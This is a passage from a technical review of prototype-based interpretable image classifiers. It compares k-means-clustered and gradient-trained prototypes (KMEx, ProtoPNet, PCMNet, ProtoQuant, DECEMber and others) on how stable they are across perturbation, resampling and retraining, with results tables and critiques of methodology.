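KMEx has no ghosted prototypes almost by construction. When k-means stops, each centre is the mean of a group of images that are closer to it than to any other centre of their class. A centre would be ghosted only if its group were empty or every image in it lay closer to a prototype of another class. ProtoVAE also used nearly all its prototypes on four data sets, but 64% were ghosted on STL-10 and 56% on QuickDraw, the two data sets where its areas were smallest. Training may have gone badly on those two.

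A ghosted prototype misleads the user about how many examples the model relies on. KMEx classifies an image by its nearest prototype alone, so a ghosted one would not affect any training image's class. But ProtoPNet adds up the scores of all its prototypes, so one that is never the best match can still contribute.

A model can use all its prototypes and still have different ones in each run. Suppose one KMEx run divides the sevens in MNIST by slant and another divides them by whether they have a crossbar. Neither run has a ghosted prototype, but the user sees different examples. Ghosting does matter for measuring agreement between runs, because the data may not constrain the position of an unused prototype. It could end up somewhere different in each run and raise the matching distance, even if the prototypes that users see stay the same.

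To compare heat maps, Gautam and colleagues scaled each one so that its pixel values added up to 1. If e is the new model's map and b the original network's, the divergence is

$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} e\,\log\frac{e}{b}.$$

The divergence is zero when the maps are identical. If a map has only two pixels, and their values change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. On every data set, even the trained model with the lowest divergence had roughly four to eight times the divergence of KMEx.

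This is good evidence that KMEx explains the network it came from, but the result follows largely from the shared encoder. The trained models' heat maps were compared with those of a network with different weights. Two ordinary ResNet34s trained from different seeds would also produce somewhat different heat maps, and without a measurement of that difference, it is unclear how much of ProtoPNet's 0.75 on MNIST comes from its prototypes. Testing stability under retraining would require comparing the heat maps of one KMEx model with those of another built on a retrained encoder.

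### k-means on the trained models' embeddings

In an experiment from the same study, Gautam and colleagues kept the encoders of trained ProtoPNet, FLINT and ProtoVAE models fixed, discarded the prototypes, and ran k-means on the embeddings. Because the embeddings are the same, differences between the original and k-means versions come from the prototypes and the functions applied to them.

They used this design to study how diverse the prototypes are. For each prototype, their measure uses a softmax to convert its similarities to all the prototypes, including itself, into shares, then computes how evenly those shares are spread. The value is near 0 if each prototype is similar only to itself and 1 if it is equally similar to all of them, so lower values mean more diversity. With k-means prototypes, FLINT's value on MNIST fell from 0.991 to 0.455, and it improved similarly on the other data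 sets. ProtoVAE's values hardly changed. ProtoPNet's got worse on six data sets, for example rising from 0.172 to 0.335 on MNIST.

In the pictures, however, ProtoPNet's original MNIST prototypes included many near-duplicates, especially for the digits 1, 4, 5 and 7, while the k-means prototypes from the same encoder were visibly more varied. On CelebA, where each portrait has labels for 40 attributes, adding ProtoPNet prototypes beyond 12 never raised the number of attributes covered by their nearest images above 32. With k-means, coverage kept growing as prototypes were added. The numerical measure may not have captured these differences because it uses each model's own similarity function, which the conversion replaces along with the prototypes.

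Gautam and colleagues did not report robustness for these converted models. Doing so would have come much closer to showing whether clustering or joint training gives more stable prototypes. One could add the same noise to the same images and count how often the nearest prototype changes, first with ProtoPNet's learned prototypes and then with the k-means centres. L would be the same in both cases, so any difference would have to come from the prototypes' positions. Gautam's repository already supports the conversion for all three models.

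### Replacing k-means with a related algorithm

The study also included another clustering method, bisecting k-means, which splits a set of points into two groups, then splits one group at a time until there are enough. The accuracies below are in percent, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Data | k-means | Bisecting k-means |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 ± 0.0 | 75.1 ± 2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 ± 0.1 | 62.0 ± 6.7 |
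| SVHN | 92.4 ± 0.1 | 57.1 ± 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 ± 0.1 | 51.1 ± 6.0 |
| STL-10 | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 58.9 ± 4.0 |
| QuickDraw | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 26.4 ± 0.8 |

Gautam and colleagues explain the collapse by arguing that repeated splitting is unlikely to place a small number of centres where the data accumulate. The collapse might also partly reflect how they implemented the algorithm. In a separate test, they found that KMEx's accuracy barely depended on the number of prototypes, even with one per class. If the average of a class is enough to recognise it, averages of its subgroups should not do so much worse.

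The deviations are more relevant to stability. Ordinary k-means gives almost the same accuracy every time, so differences between the encoders can't explain why the accuracy of the bisecting version varies by several points. The bisecting version's prototypes must have changed substantially between runs. A frozen encoder and a clustering algorithm therefore don't guarantee stable prototypes. The small deviations for ordinary k-means don't prove that its prototypes are stable, since different divisions of a well-separated class can give the same accuracy.

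### The 2026 comparison with ProtoPNet

Boubekki and Clemmensen revisited the comparison in 2026 on MNIST, STL-10 and the CUB bird dataset. They again used a pretrained ResNet34, with five prototypes per class, or ten per class for CUB. Besides KMEx, they tested two versions that cluster the embeddings of image regions. The first uses the encoder's final output, as ProtoPNet does. The second combines the outputs of the last three blocks of layers, which gives more detailed maps. Both classify an image by a majority vote of its regions. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

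| Model | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet34 | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| KMEx | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| k-means on regions, final output | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| k-means on regions, last three blocks | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4 | 72.7 | 66.4 |

Clustering again preserves nearly all of the original network's accuracy, and the region version loses about four points on the birds. A simpler region version reached 70.0% in the 2024 study.

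ProtoPNet does much worse here than in earlier work. On STL-10 it reached 88.1% in the 2024 study, 3.7 points below the original network, but here it is 13.4 points below. It classified only 74.2% of its own training images correctly, which suggests that training did not succeed. On the birds, Huang and colleagues had obtained 79.2% from ProtoPNet with the same type of encoder. ProtoPNet also did poorly in the 2022 study by Gautam and colleagues, where it reached 58.7% on QuickDraw with a small encoder, compared with 87.8% two years later with a ResNet34. Its accuracy evidently depends heavily on the encoder and training settings, so a stability test against a poorly trained ProtoPNet could make clustering look better than it is.

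Boubekki and Clemmensen also measured how well prototypes match the data, using the average cosine similarity between a prototype and the embeddings of its own class or of other classes. For KMEx with five prototypes per class, the similarity averaged between 0.83 and 0.87 for the same class and between 0.30 and 0.45 for others. The weight vectors of the original network's final layer averaged only about 0.5 for their own class. ProtoPNet's same-class and other-class averages were 1.00 and 1.00 on MNIST, 0.95 and 0.92 on STL-10, and 0.98 and 0.97 on the birds.

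ProtoPNet's embeddings therefore all point in nearly the same direction, whatever their class, so the matching distance overstates how well two sets of prototypes agree. If even unrelated prototypes have a cosine similarity of 0.97, the two sets are only about 0.03 apart. Subtracting the average embedding first, or using ordinary distances relative to the spread of the data, would reduce the problem.

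High alignment also does not imply stability. If k-means divides a class differently in a second run, the new centres are still averages of that class's embeddings and can align with them just as well. Boubekki and Clemmensen did not add noise to the images or compare the prototypes from their five runs. Their region version would have suited both tests because it produces part prototypes for the CUB birds, the data set for which Huang and colleagues designed the consistency and stability scores.

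## Prototypes clustered during training

Clustering can take place while the encoder is still training. In a hybrid model, gradient descent trains the encoder, and a clustering step computes the prototypes from the embeddings. This avoids what *OPAL* calls the "moving target" problem of joint training, in which the model has to fit prototypes to embeddings that keep shifting. A prototype that is an average of embeddings can follow them without a loss term to move it.

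### Non-learnable prototypes in image segmentation

An influential version of the idea comes from semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel in an image a class such as "road" or "person". In *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the class vectors in the last layer of a standard segmentation network are already prototypes of a sort. As in the image classifiers that Boubekki and Clemmensen examined, these vectors need not be typical of their classes.

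Zhou and colleagues replaced them with non-learnable prototypes. Each class has ten, and each prototype is the centre of a group of that class's pixel embeddings. Gradient descent still trains the encoder, but it never changes the prototypes directly. After each batch of images, a clustering step divides the pixels of each class among its prototypes. Every prototype p then moves a little towards the mean z̄ of its new pixels:

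$$p\leftarrow\mu p+(1-\mu)\bar z .$$

This is a moving average. With μ = 0.999, the value Zhou and colleagues chose, a prototype at distance 1 from the batch mean moves by only 0.001, so one unusual batch has little effect. The weight of the starting position falls to half after about 700 updates and below 1% after 5,000. The starting position can still matter because it influences which pixels are assigned to each prototype early on.

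Slow updates also helped accuracy. On ADE20K, a scene dataset with 150 classes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 46.4% with μ = 0.999 and 44.9% with μ = 0, which replaces each prototype outright after every batch. The aim was to improve segmentation, and the experiments did not test whether the prototypes stayed the same between runs.

### Balanced assignment

If every pixel simply joined its nearest prototype, one well-placed prototype could attract all the pixels of its class and leave the others with none. Zhou and colleagues therefore require equal shares. With N pixels and K prototypes, each prototype must receive N/K pixels. Let s be the cosine similarity between prototype k and pixel n, and a the share of the pixel that goes to that prototype. The assignment solves

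$$\max_{a\ge0}\ \sum_{k,n}a_{kn}s_{kn}-\kappa\sum_{k,n}a_{kn}\log a_{kn},\qquad \sum_k a_{kn}=1,\quad \sum_n a_{kn}=\frac NK .$$

The second term allows a pixel to belong partly to several prototypes, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The solution is the table of values exp(s/κ) with each row and column multiplied by a suitable factor. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds these factors by alternately rescaling the rows and columns to their required totals.

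For example, with two prototypes, A and B, and four pixels, each prototype must receive two pixels. All four pixels are more similar to A than to B. The difference is largest for pixel 1, at about 0.17, which makes A's entry 32 times B's when κ is 0.05.

| Stage | Prototype | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 32 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 54 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
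| After one round | A | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.60 |
| | B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 2.40 |
| End | A | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| | B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

Pixels 3 and 4 are assigned mostly to B, although both resemble A more. B then moves towards them and starts to represent something distinct. Dividing 10,000 pixels among ten prototypes takes 2.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough to do after every batch.

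Giving each prototype an equal share of the examples prevents unused prototypes, but real groups are rarely the same size. If one group is much larger than the other, balanced assignment has to split the larger one, and the data may not determine where. Small classes are also a problem. *Proto-FG3D* (Ma, Cong and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to classify 3D shapes from 12 views each. The largest class has 2,027 training shapes, but the smallest has 14, which at 20 prototypes per class leaves only about eight views per prototype, so averaging can do little to steady the centres. The paper's results are for accuracy, which improved for every network tested.

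### From pixels to parts of a bird

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to part prototypes in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. They argued that the prototypes in existing models often repeat one another. Their encoder is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small square patches and produces an embedding for each.

In the first of two training stages, the encoder is frozen and the prototypes start as small random vectors. For each batch, the method removes the background patches, sorts the rest by species, and divides each species' patches evenly among its prototypes. A moving average then shifts each prototype towards a weighted combination of its patches. This stage is close to k-means, except that the groups have equal sizes and the centres move batch by batch.

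The supplement to *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) gives a batch size of 128 randomly drawn photographs. The CUB bird data have 200 species, so a species that appears in a batch usually appears only once. The balance rule therefore mostly divides a single bird among five prototypes, with about a fifth assigned to each. This probably helps the prototypes represent different parts, but if a wing fills half of the visible bird, at least two prototypes must cover it.

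The second stage fixes the prototypes and tunes the encoder. Instead of retraining the whole transformer, Zhu and colleagues add one block of layers and train it with two losses. One is the usual cross-entropy. The other, which comes from the segmentation method, holds each patch to its prototype. For a patch z with assigned prototype p, this holding loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot p/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot p/\tau}+\sum_{p'\ne p}e^{z\cdot p'/\tau}},$$

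where p′ runs over all the other prototypes and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.1 and only one other prototype, a patch with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 contributes 0.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.4, the contribution drops to 0.007.

The loss pulls head patches towards the head prototype and pushes wing patches away from it. This widens the gap in the 2Lδ condition between the head prototype's best match and patches from other parts, so noise is less likely to move the box to the wing. The loss does not directly limit L, the encoder's sensitivity.

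### Stability on the CUB birds

Zhu and colleagues used the consistency and stability scores to compare their method with jointly trained models. The table gives results in percent for five prototypes per species and DINOv2 ViT-B, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images. The strongest competing model trained with constraints is the complete model of Huang and colleagues, which includes score aggregation and shallow-deep alignment.

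| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered prototypes | 66.40 | 82.97 |
| Complete model of Huang and colleagues | 67.80 | 74.40 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.83 | 80.43 |

Clustering scores 8.6 points higher than the constrained model on stability, with nearly the same consistency. Deformable ProtoPNet comes closer on stability, but fewer than 3% of its prototypes consistently match the same part across birds, so its explanations are of little use. Clustering did not come first in every setup, for instance when using an earlier encoder, DINO ViT-B/16, with three prototypes per species. PIP-Net's stability score of 89.7% in the *OPAL* comparison is also higher than any here, though it comes from a different encoder.

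The results are single values without error bars or repeated runs, whereas Huang and colleagues averaged their own model over four seeds. The 8.6-point gap is large, but it's unclear how much of it would remain with other seeds.

The methods also changed the encoder in different ways. According to the supplement, the rival models had three added transformer blocks, after the fourth, eighth and twelfth original blocks, while the clustering method tunes only one. All other settings for the rivals came from their original implementations, most of which used convolutional networks. Training may therefore have moved the rivals further from a stable pretrained encoder, using settings that were not chosen for it.

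Training does not seem to have failed, at least for the main competing model, by Huang and colleagues. With the same encoder, it classified 91.5% of images correctly on a data set of cars and 88.1% on one of dogs, compared with 93.6% and 88.6% for clustering. Augmentation only rotated, skewed, sheared or flipped the photographs, so no method was trained on noisy images of birds.

Removing the background is another difference. Without this step, the clustered prototypes' consistency falls from 66.40% to 29.67%, far below the rival's. Their stability barely changes, from 82.97% to 82.85%, perhaps partly because prototypes that match only sky count as stable. The background step therefore can't explain the lead in stability, although a different way of finding the background, based on the transformer's attention, lowered the stability score to 79.97%.

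### How tuning the encoder affects the result

An ablation by Zhu and colleagues on the same bird data gives a better idea of where the stability comes from. The values are percentages.

| Version | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 83.37 | 77.96 |
| Tuned encoder, no holding loss | 77.67 | 90.78 |
| Full model | 82.97 | 91.02 |
| No balance constraints in the clustering | 75.50 | 9.25 |

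The frozen encoder gives the most stable prototypes but misclassifies more than a fifth of the birds. Tuning it without the holding loss adds almost 13 points of accuracy and costs 5.7 points of stability, as one would expect if the classification loss makes the embeddings more sensitive. Khan and colleagues saw the same effect on handwritten digits. Adding the holding loss recovers 5.3 of the 5.7 points with no loss of accuracy. (The full model's accuracy is 90.82% in the main comparison, so differences of a few tenths mean little.)

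The holding loss helps explain the lead over Huang and colleagues' model. Without it, clustering scores 77.67%, only 3.3 points above that model's 74.40%, so more than half of the 8.6-point lead depends on a constraint on the encoder and not on clustering alone. The remaining 3.3 points could come from the clustered prototypes, from tuning one block instead of three, or from chance. A cleaner comparison would fit the prototypes of Huang and colleagues' model on the same frozen encoder, or give both methods the same added blocks and holding loss.

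The version without balance constraints classifies only 9% of the birds correctly, probably because most patches of a species collapse onto one prototype. Yet its stability score is higher than that of the rival in the main comparison. With a good pretrained encoder, even badly placed prototypes seem to get a fairly high stability score. *OPAL* reports a similar collapse in a model with fixed prototypes. When its prototypes don't have to compete for regions, those of a single class mostly match the same spot in the photograph, and its measure of collapse rises from 1.7% to 77.3% on the birds. The measure is 0% when every prototype matches a different spot and 100% when all match the same one.

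Clustered prototypes can therefore be more stable under perturbation than learned ones, and they can keep most of that advantage after tuning if a loss holds the patches in place. The experiment does not test stability under refitting or retraining. Such a test should be easy, because the second stage never moves the prototypes, so the matching distance applies to any two runs that start from the same pretrained encoder. However, as with OPAL's fixed axes, two runs with matching prototypes could still give different explanations.

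### Clustering parts that a network has learned

*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) presents PCMNet, a model that uses both kinds of prototype. Gradient descent first trains the network to divide images into parts, such as the lights and grille of a car, and to learn one prototype for each part. A loss penalises features that are more than 0.3 from their part's prototype, and pairs of prototypes that are less than 1.5 apart.

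The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then looks for dense groups among the features of each part, separately for each class. It does not need a preset number of clusters or random starting centres. The centres of these groups become the concepts in the explanation, such as rectangular or round lights. The encoder keeps changing during training, so PCMNet repeats the clustering every five epochs (passes through the training data). A final layer predicts the class mainly from the similarities to the centres.

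For PCMNet's stability score, Alehdaghi and colleagues compute concept vectors on ten subsets of the data, pair the vectors from different subsets with the Hungarian algorithm, and average the pairs' cosine similarities. The score is therefore much like one minus the matching distance and mainly measures resampling stability. Unlike the scores of Huang and colleagues, it involves no noise. It appears below as a percentage.

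| Model | Cars | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 65.4 | 60.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 69.6 | 63.6 |
| PIP-Net | 60.8 | 65.9 |
| ProtoViT | 57.3 | 56.4 |
| MCPNet | 64.3 | 58.4 |
| PCMNet | 71.5 | 68.5 |

PCMNet comes first on both data sets, but by small margins (1.9 points on cars and 2.6 on birds), and the stability scores have no standard deviations. PIP-Net, which does very well under image noise, scores below the ordinary network on cars, while ProtoPNet, which has no stability constraint, comes second there. A model's stability under noise is evidently a poor guide to how it responds to different data.

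The size of the subsets also affects how demanding the test is. If each subset leaves out a tenth of the data, any two share eight-ninths of their images, and von Luxburg's trivial stability becomes a concern. If the subsets are separate tenths of the data, each contains only about three training photographs per bird species. For PCMNet, the test covers the clustering and concept steps, which suggests that the encoder stays the same. An equivalent test is less clear for ProtoPNet or PIP-Net, which have no separate clustering step.

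PCMNet's lead may not come from clustering. Alehdaghi and colleagues removed the clustering in an ablation, but they report only accuracy and how much the prediction depends on the top concepts, not stability. When they covered the image region behind the strongest concept, PCMNet's accuracy fell more slowly than that of ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. In that case the prediction stays the same because PCMNet can use other parts of the object, so the explanation has to change.

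### Gradient descent as a form of clustering

On a frozen encoder, the difference between the two routes can almost disappear. ProtoQuant's prototypes minimise the squared distance from each region's embedding z to its most similar prototype c, much like k-means. The gradient of that distance with respect to c is 2(c − z), so a gradient step of size η gives

$$c\leftarrow c-2\eta(c-z)=(1-2\eta)c+2\eta z .$$

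This is the moving-average update, and η = 0.0005 corresponds to μ = 0.999. The match isn't exact because the optimiser that Janusz and colleagues use rescales its steps. But the similarity means that gradient training need not make prototypes less stable than clustering does. Much depends on whether the encoder changes during training and what other terms the loss includes.

Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant on a benchmark that slightly modifies images of birds. The columns show how much the prototypes' scores, locations and ranks change, and how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses. Lower values are better in every column.

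| Model | Score | Location | Rank | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Convolutional encoders* | | | | |
| ProtoPNet | 23.70 | 24.00 | 13.50 | 8.20 |
| TesNet | 3.40 | 16.00 | 2.90 | 5.80 |
| ProtoPool | 11.20 | 31.80 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| ProtoQuant | 6.80 | 11.72 | 0.34 | 1.73 |
| *Transformer encoders* | | | | |
| ProtoViT | 2.92 | 21.68 | 1.28 | 2.60 |
| InfoDisent | 0.11 | 0.37 | 13.66 | 16.45 |
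| ProtoQuant | 0.07 | 20.30 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

ProtoQuant leads on most measures, but among the convolutional models TesNet's scores change less than ProtoQuant's, and InfoDisent, which also works on a frozen encoder, has by far the most stable box locations. However, InfoDisent's predictions change enough to lower its accuracy by 16 points.

The convolutional comparison favours ProtoQuant, whose newer encoder classified 87.9% of the unmodified birds correctly, compared with 76–82% for the others. ProtoViT is a better match because it uses the same type of transformer and has similar accuracy (85.4% to ProtoQuant's 85.2%). ProtoQuant's scores and ranks are much steadier than ProtoViT's, but its locations move almost as much. Janusz and colleagues attribute this movement to imprecise methods of drawing the matching regions. ProtoQuant's sharp softmax may partly explain its very small score changes,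 because it can push scores so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in similarity barely affects them.

With a frozen encoder, ProtoQuant needs longer explanations to stay accurate. When Janusz and colleagues pruned it to at most ten prototypes per class, its accuracy on the birds fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further tuning brought accuracy back to 86.1%. This shorter version would be easier for a user to read, but the stability results do not include a separate test of it.

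*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) relies even less on gradient descent. Its frozen encoder, DINOv3, turns each photograph into 196 patch embeddings. The method keeps the 30% that receive the most attention from the transformer and groups them with k-means within each photograph. A second round of k-means condenses the groups from all the photographs into 96 prototypes. Gradient descent then trains only a small set of weights and thresholds that determine how the prototypes contribute to the prediction. Two runs on the same photographs could still produce different prototypes, because any differences in the first round of k-means carry over to the second.

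## Agreement between repeated runs

Few studies compare the prototypes themselves between runs, so some of the best measurements come from related fields, where researchers cluster language model features or neuron responses.

### Refitting k-means on fixed features

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* looks at problems that language models failed to solve. It describes each problem by three numbers, computed from the token probabilities in the failed attempts, and uses k-means to sort 1,625 problems into four clusters. The reference clustering started from centres supplied by a rule-based classifier. To check whether the clusters depended on those centres, the study repeated k-means from 50 random starts and matched each result to the reference clusters using the Hungarian algorithm.

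It then assigned 251 failures of another model family, R1-Distill, to the clusters from each run. In the reference clustering, 82.9% of these failures fell into one cluster. The same cluster was dominant in 42 of the 50 repeated runs, so two runs picked at random have about a 70% chance of both matching the reference. The dominant cluster held between 71% and 82% of the R1-Distill failures in every run, but in the other eight runs it corresponded to a different reference cluster.

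This result covers one group of points and doesn't show how far the four centres moved. It also comes from data with only three features, while a KMEx embedding has 512.

The test does not measure the effect of retraining the encoder, which would give k-means new points that might form different groups. Suppose the encoder separates photographs of woodpeckers by pose, but after retraining it separates them by plumage. k-means could find the pose groups from every start before retraining and the plumage groups from every start afterward. Refit stability would be perfect both times, but the user would see different prototypes.

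### Resampling mixture prototypes

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) measured resampling stability in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* for PCX, a method that computes prototypes for a trained classifier. PCX first computes relevances, which are the contributions of each neuron in a layer to the class score of each training image. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of each class and uses the centres of the mixture as prototypes. As with KMEx, the user sees the training image closest to each centre. For example, one flamingo prototype represents flamingos standing in water.

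To test stability, Dreyer and colleagues computed five prototypes per class on each of ten subsets of the data. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the prototypes and measured the cosine similarity of each pair. The table gives their results for 20 ImageNet classes as percentages, averaged over each network's layers. Coverage is how often the method assigns a new image to the correct class out of eight related animal classes, so guessing would score 12.5%.

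| Prototypes computed from | Measure | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevances | Stability | 91.7 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Relevances | Coverage | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Maximum activations | Stability | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Maximum activations | Coverage | 27.5 | 39.5 | 36.1 |

Prototypes computed from activations seem almost perfectly stable, but they describe the classes much less well. Part of their stability probably comes from how it is measured. Dreyer and colleagues compared each prototype with a vector whose entries are all equal, and their results imply a cosine similarity of about 0.93 for the activation prototypes of VGG-16. Two such prototypes with nothing else in common would still have a similarity of about 0.93², or 0.86. For prototypes computed from relevances, the same calculation gives at most 0.40, so their stability of 91.7% is more meaningful.

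As with PCMNet's score, the test is mild if the subsets overlap heavily, and the classifier stays fixed throughout.

Stability fell and coverage rose as Dreyer and colleagues added prototypes. With one prototype per class, the mixture's only centre is the class mean, so there is only one way to group the images. Each additional prototype increases the number of ways to divide them.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared Gaussian mixtures with k-means, but only for coverage and the detection of unusual images. Coverage with k-means was 55.7%, 62.8% and 66.9% on the three networks, slightly below the mixture's 56.4%, 66.5% and 71.3%. On ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, most of the gain came from the shapes of the clusters rather than better centres. They warn that their estimates of these shapes become unstable with few data points. Their mixture also starts from k-means centres, so poor centres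 can affect its result.

### Retraining a model of neurons

The most detailed test of retraining comes from neuroscience. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how neurons in animals' eyes and brains respond to images and films. Each network uses one encoder for all the neurons and gives each neuron its own vector of weights, which serves as its embedding. The predicted response is the dot product of this vector with the encoder's features at one place in the image. Neurons with similar vectors respond to similar features, so clusters of vectors might correspond to cell types.

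Such clusters would be weak evidence for cell types if they changed whenever someone retrained the model. Nellen and colleagues therefore trained each model with three seeds and compared the clusters with the adjusted Rand index. The index can compare retrained models because every run clusters the same neurons.

As a baseline, they trained the model without any clustering and then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the finished embeddings. Their own method, DECEMber, clusters during training. It first trains the model as usual for a few epochs and uses k-means to find starting centres. After that, it repeats three steps for every batch:

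1. It computes q, the share of each neuron that belongs to each cluster.
2. It recomputes the centre and spread of each cluster from these shares.
3. It takes a gradient step that changes the encoder and the neurons' embeddings, but not the centres.

With i for neurons and j for clusters, the gradient step minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{model}}+\beta\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{q_{ij}^2/f_j}{\sum_k q_{ik}^2/f_k},\qquad f_j=\sum_i q_{ij}.$$

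The first term penalises poor predictions of the responses. The second, weighted by β, pulls the shares q towards p, a sharper version of q. For example, if there are two clusters of equal size and a neuron has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, its target shares are 0.94 and 0.06, so training moves it closer to the cluster it already resembles more. Like the segmentation method of Zhou and colleagues, DECEMber uses gradient descent for the encoder and clustering for the prototypes.

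On a marmoset retina, where biologists already know the cell types, DECEMber had an adjusted Rand index of 0.96 ± 0.01 across the three seeds, higher than k-means or a mixture fitted after training. The evaluation used 145 labelled cells of four types, one of which had only five cells. k-means was sensitive to its starting centres here even when the model stayed the same. On a second retina with two clearly separate types, all three methods reached an index of 1.

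The visual cortex of the mouse was much harder. It has no established functional types, and Nellen and colleagues tried between 5 and 60 clusters on 54,569 neurons from seven mice. They made three comparisons:

| What changed between runs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only the start of the mixture, on one trained model | Fell sharply as clusters were added |
| The trained model, with the same seed for the mixture | Lower still |
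| The trained model, with DECEMber | About twice that of the mixture on retrained models |

With more than about 25 clusters, retrained DECEMber models agreed about as well as mixtures refitted to a single model. This is a real improvement, because retraining changes far more than refitting does. But the agreement was not necessarily high. The adjusted Rand index cannot exceed 1, so a baseline score that doubled must have been at most 0.5. Nellen and colleagues also describe the refitted mixture as extremely sensitive to its starting point when there are many clusters.

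Agreement also roughly doubled for 1,000 neurons from macaque visual cortex. In mouse retinas, it improved less in the recordings with fewer neurons.

The baseline may have been at a disadvantage because Nellen and colleagues used one fixed seed for the mixture on each retrained model. Using the best of many starts might have improved agreement. De Amorim similarly points out that the performance of k-means++ as a baseline depends on how many restarts it gets.

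Higher agreement did not show that the clusters were real cell types. If they were, agreement should have peaked near the true number of types, but it had no clear peak. Nellen and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably vary continuously. They also found that a very large β made the clusters look more distinct in plots but worsened the predictions and did not increase agreement, so distinct clusters in a plot are not good evidence of stability.

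### How far the neuron result applies to images

Neuron embeddings resemble image embeddings in the ways that matter most for clustering, since both are vectors from a trained network and retraining the network changes them. The mouse cortex may be the better comparison for image prototypes, because photographs of one bird species, like neurons in the mouse cortex, can vary gradually, with no gaps between groups.

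Image classifiers differ from the neuron model, however. Each neuron's embedding is a parameter of the model, so the clustering loss can move it separately, whereas an image's embedding is the encoder's output, which the loss can move only by changing weights that all images share. The neuron model also has a fixed set of neurons, while a classifier has to handle new photographs. Finally, most image encoders start from pretrained weights, which may make retrained versions more alike.

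The experiment shows that clusters found during training can agree better between retrained models than clusters found afterwards, but it also doesn't compare clustered prototypes with prototypes learned by gradient descent. The closest comparison is a small simulation of DEC, an older method that learns its cluster centres by gradient descent. Given 2,500 artificial neurons in two separate groups, DEC soon moved both centres to the same point, while DECEMber found the correct ones. But Nellen and colleagues attribute the failure to DEC's fixed cluster width, which was too large for these data, so the simulation isn't evidence against gradient training in general.

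### Jointly trained prototypes across seeds

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* cites ProtoTree as an example of evaluation across runs. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), which introduced ProtoTree, reports results from five runs on the CUB bird dataset. Accuracy was 82.2 ± 0.7%, and the trees had 201.6 ± 1.9 prototypes. The average distance from a prototype to the nearest training patch was 0.0020, with a standard deviation of 0.0068.

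None of these figures compares prototypes between runs. The distance shows that each prototype is very close to a real image patch, so replacing it with that patch hardly changes the model, but five trees could all have this property and still use different patches.

The same paper contains indirect evidence that the trees differed. Averaging the predictions of the five trees raised accuracy on the birds from 82.2% to 87.2%, and on a data set of cars from 86.6% to 91.5%. Averaging identical models would have changed nothing, so the trees must have made different predictions on many images. These gains don't measure how much of the difference came from the prototypes.

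Accuracy can stay nearly the same across runs even when their prototypes are unrelated. In an experiment on training one network to imitate another, *You Don't Need Aligned Representations* (2026) draws a set of prototype vectors at random and keeps them fixed. Drawing a new, independent set changed accuracy by only about 0.21 percentage points on average, close to the 0.18 points from changing the training seed.

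*AtomEx* (2026) compares explanations directly. It trains a simpler model to imitate a vision transformer's decision about one class, using groups of image regions. Three seeds gave the following results, in percent:

| | Beagle | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the transformer's decisions, by seed | 99.4, 99.5, 98.8 | 99.8, 99.7, 97.2 |
| Overlap of the regions that count towards the class | 55 | 75 |
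| Shared pixels that lie in matching groups | 73 | 87 |

The overlap is the share of pixels used by both runs among all pixels used by either. Unrelated groupings would overlap by about 16% or 17%, so the runs agree far more than they would by chance. But for the beagle, nearly half of the pixels used by either run were used by only one. The scores vary more for the school bus than for the beagle, yet the school bus's groups agree better, so the scores are a poor guide to which class has the more stable explanations. Because the transformer stayed fixed, this is closer to a test of stability under refitting than under retraining.

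*Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* attributes its similar scatter plots across ten seeds to learned prototypes settling into meaningful patterns from any starting point, much as k-means centres do. This argument is weak because k-means itself depended on its starting point in the marmoset result.

### Many equally accurate prototype networks

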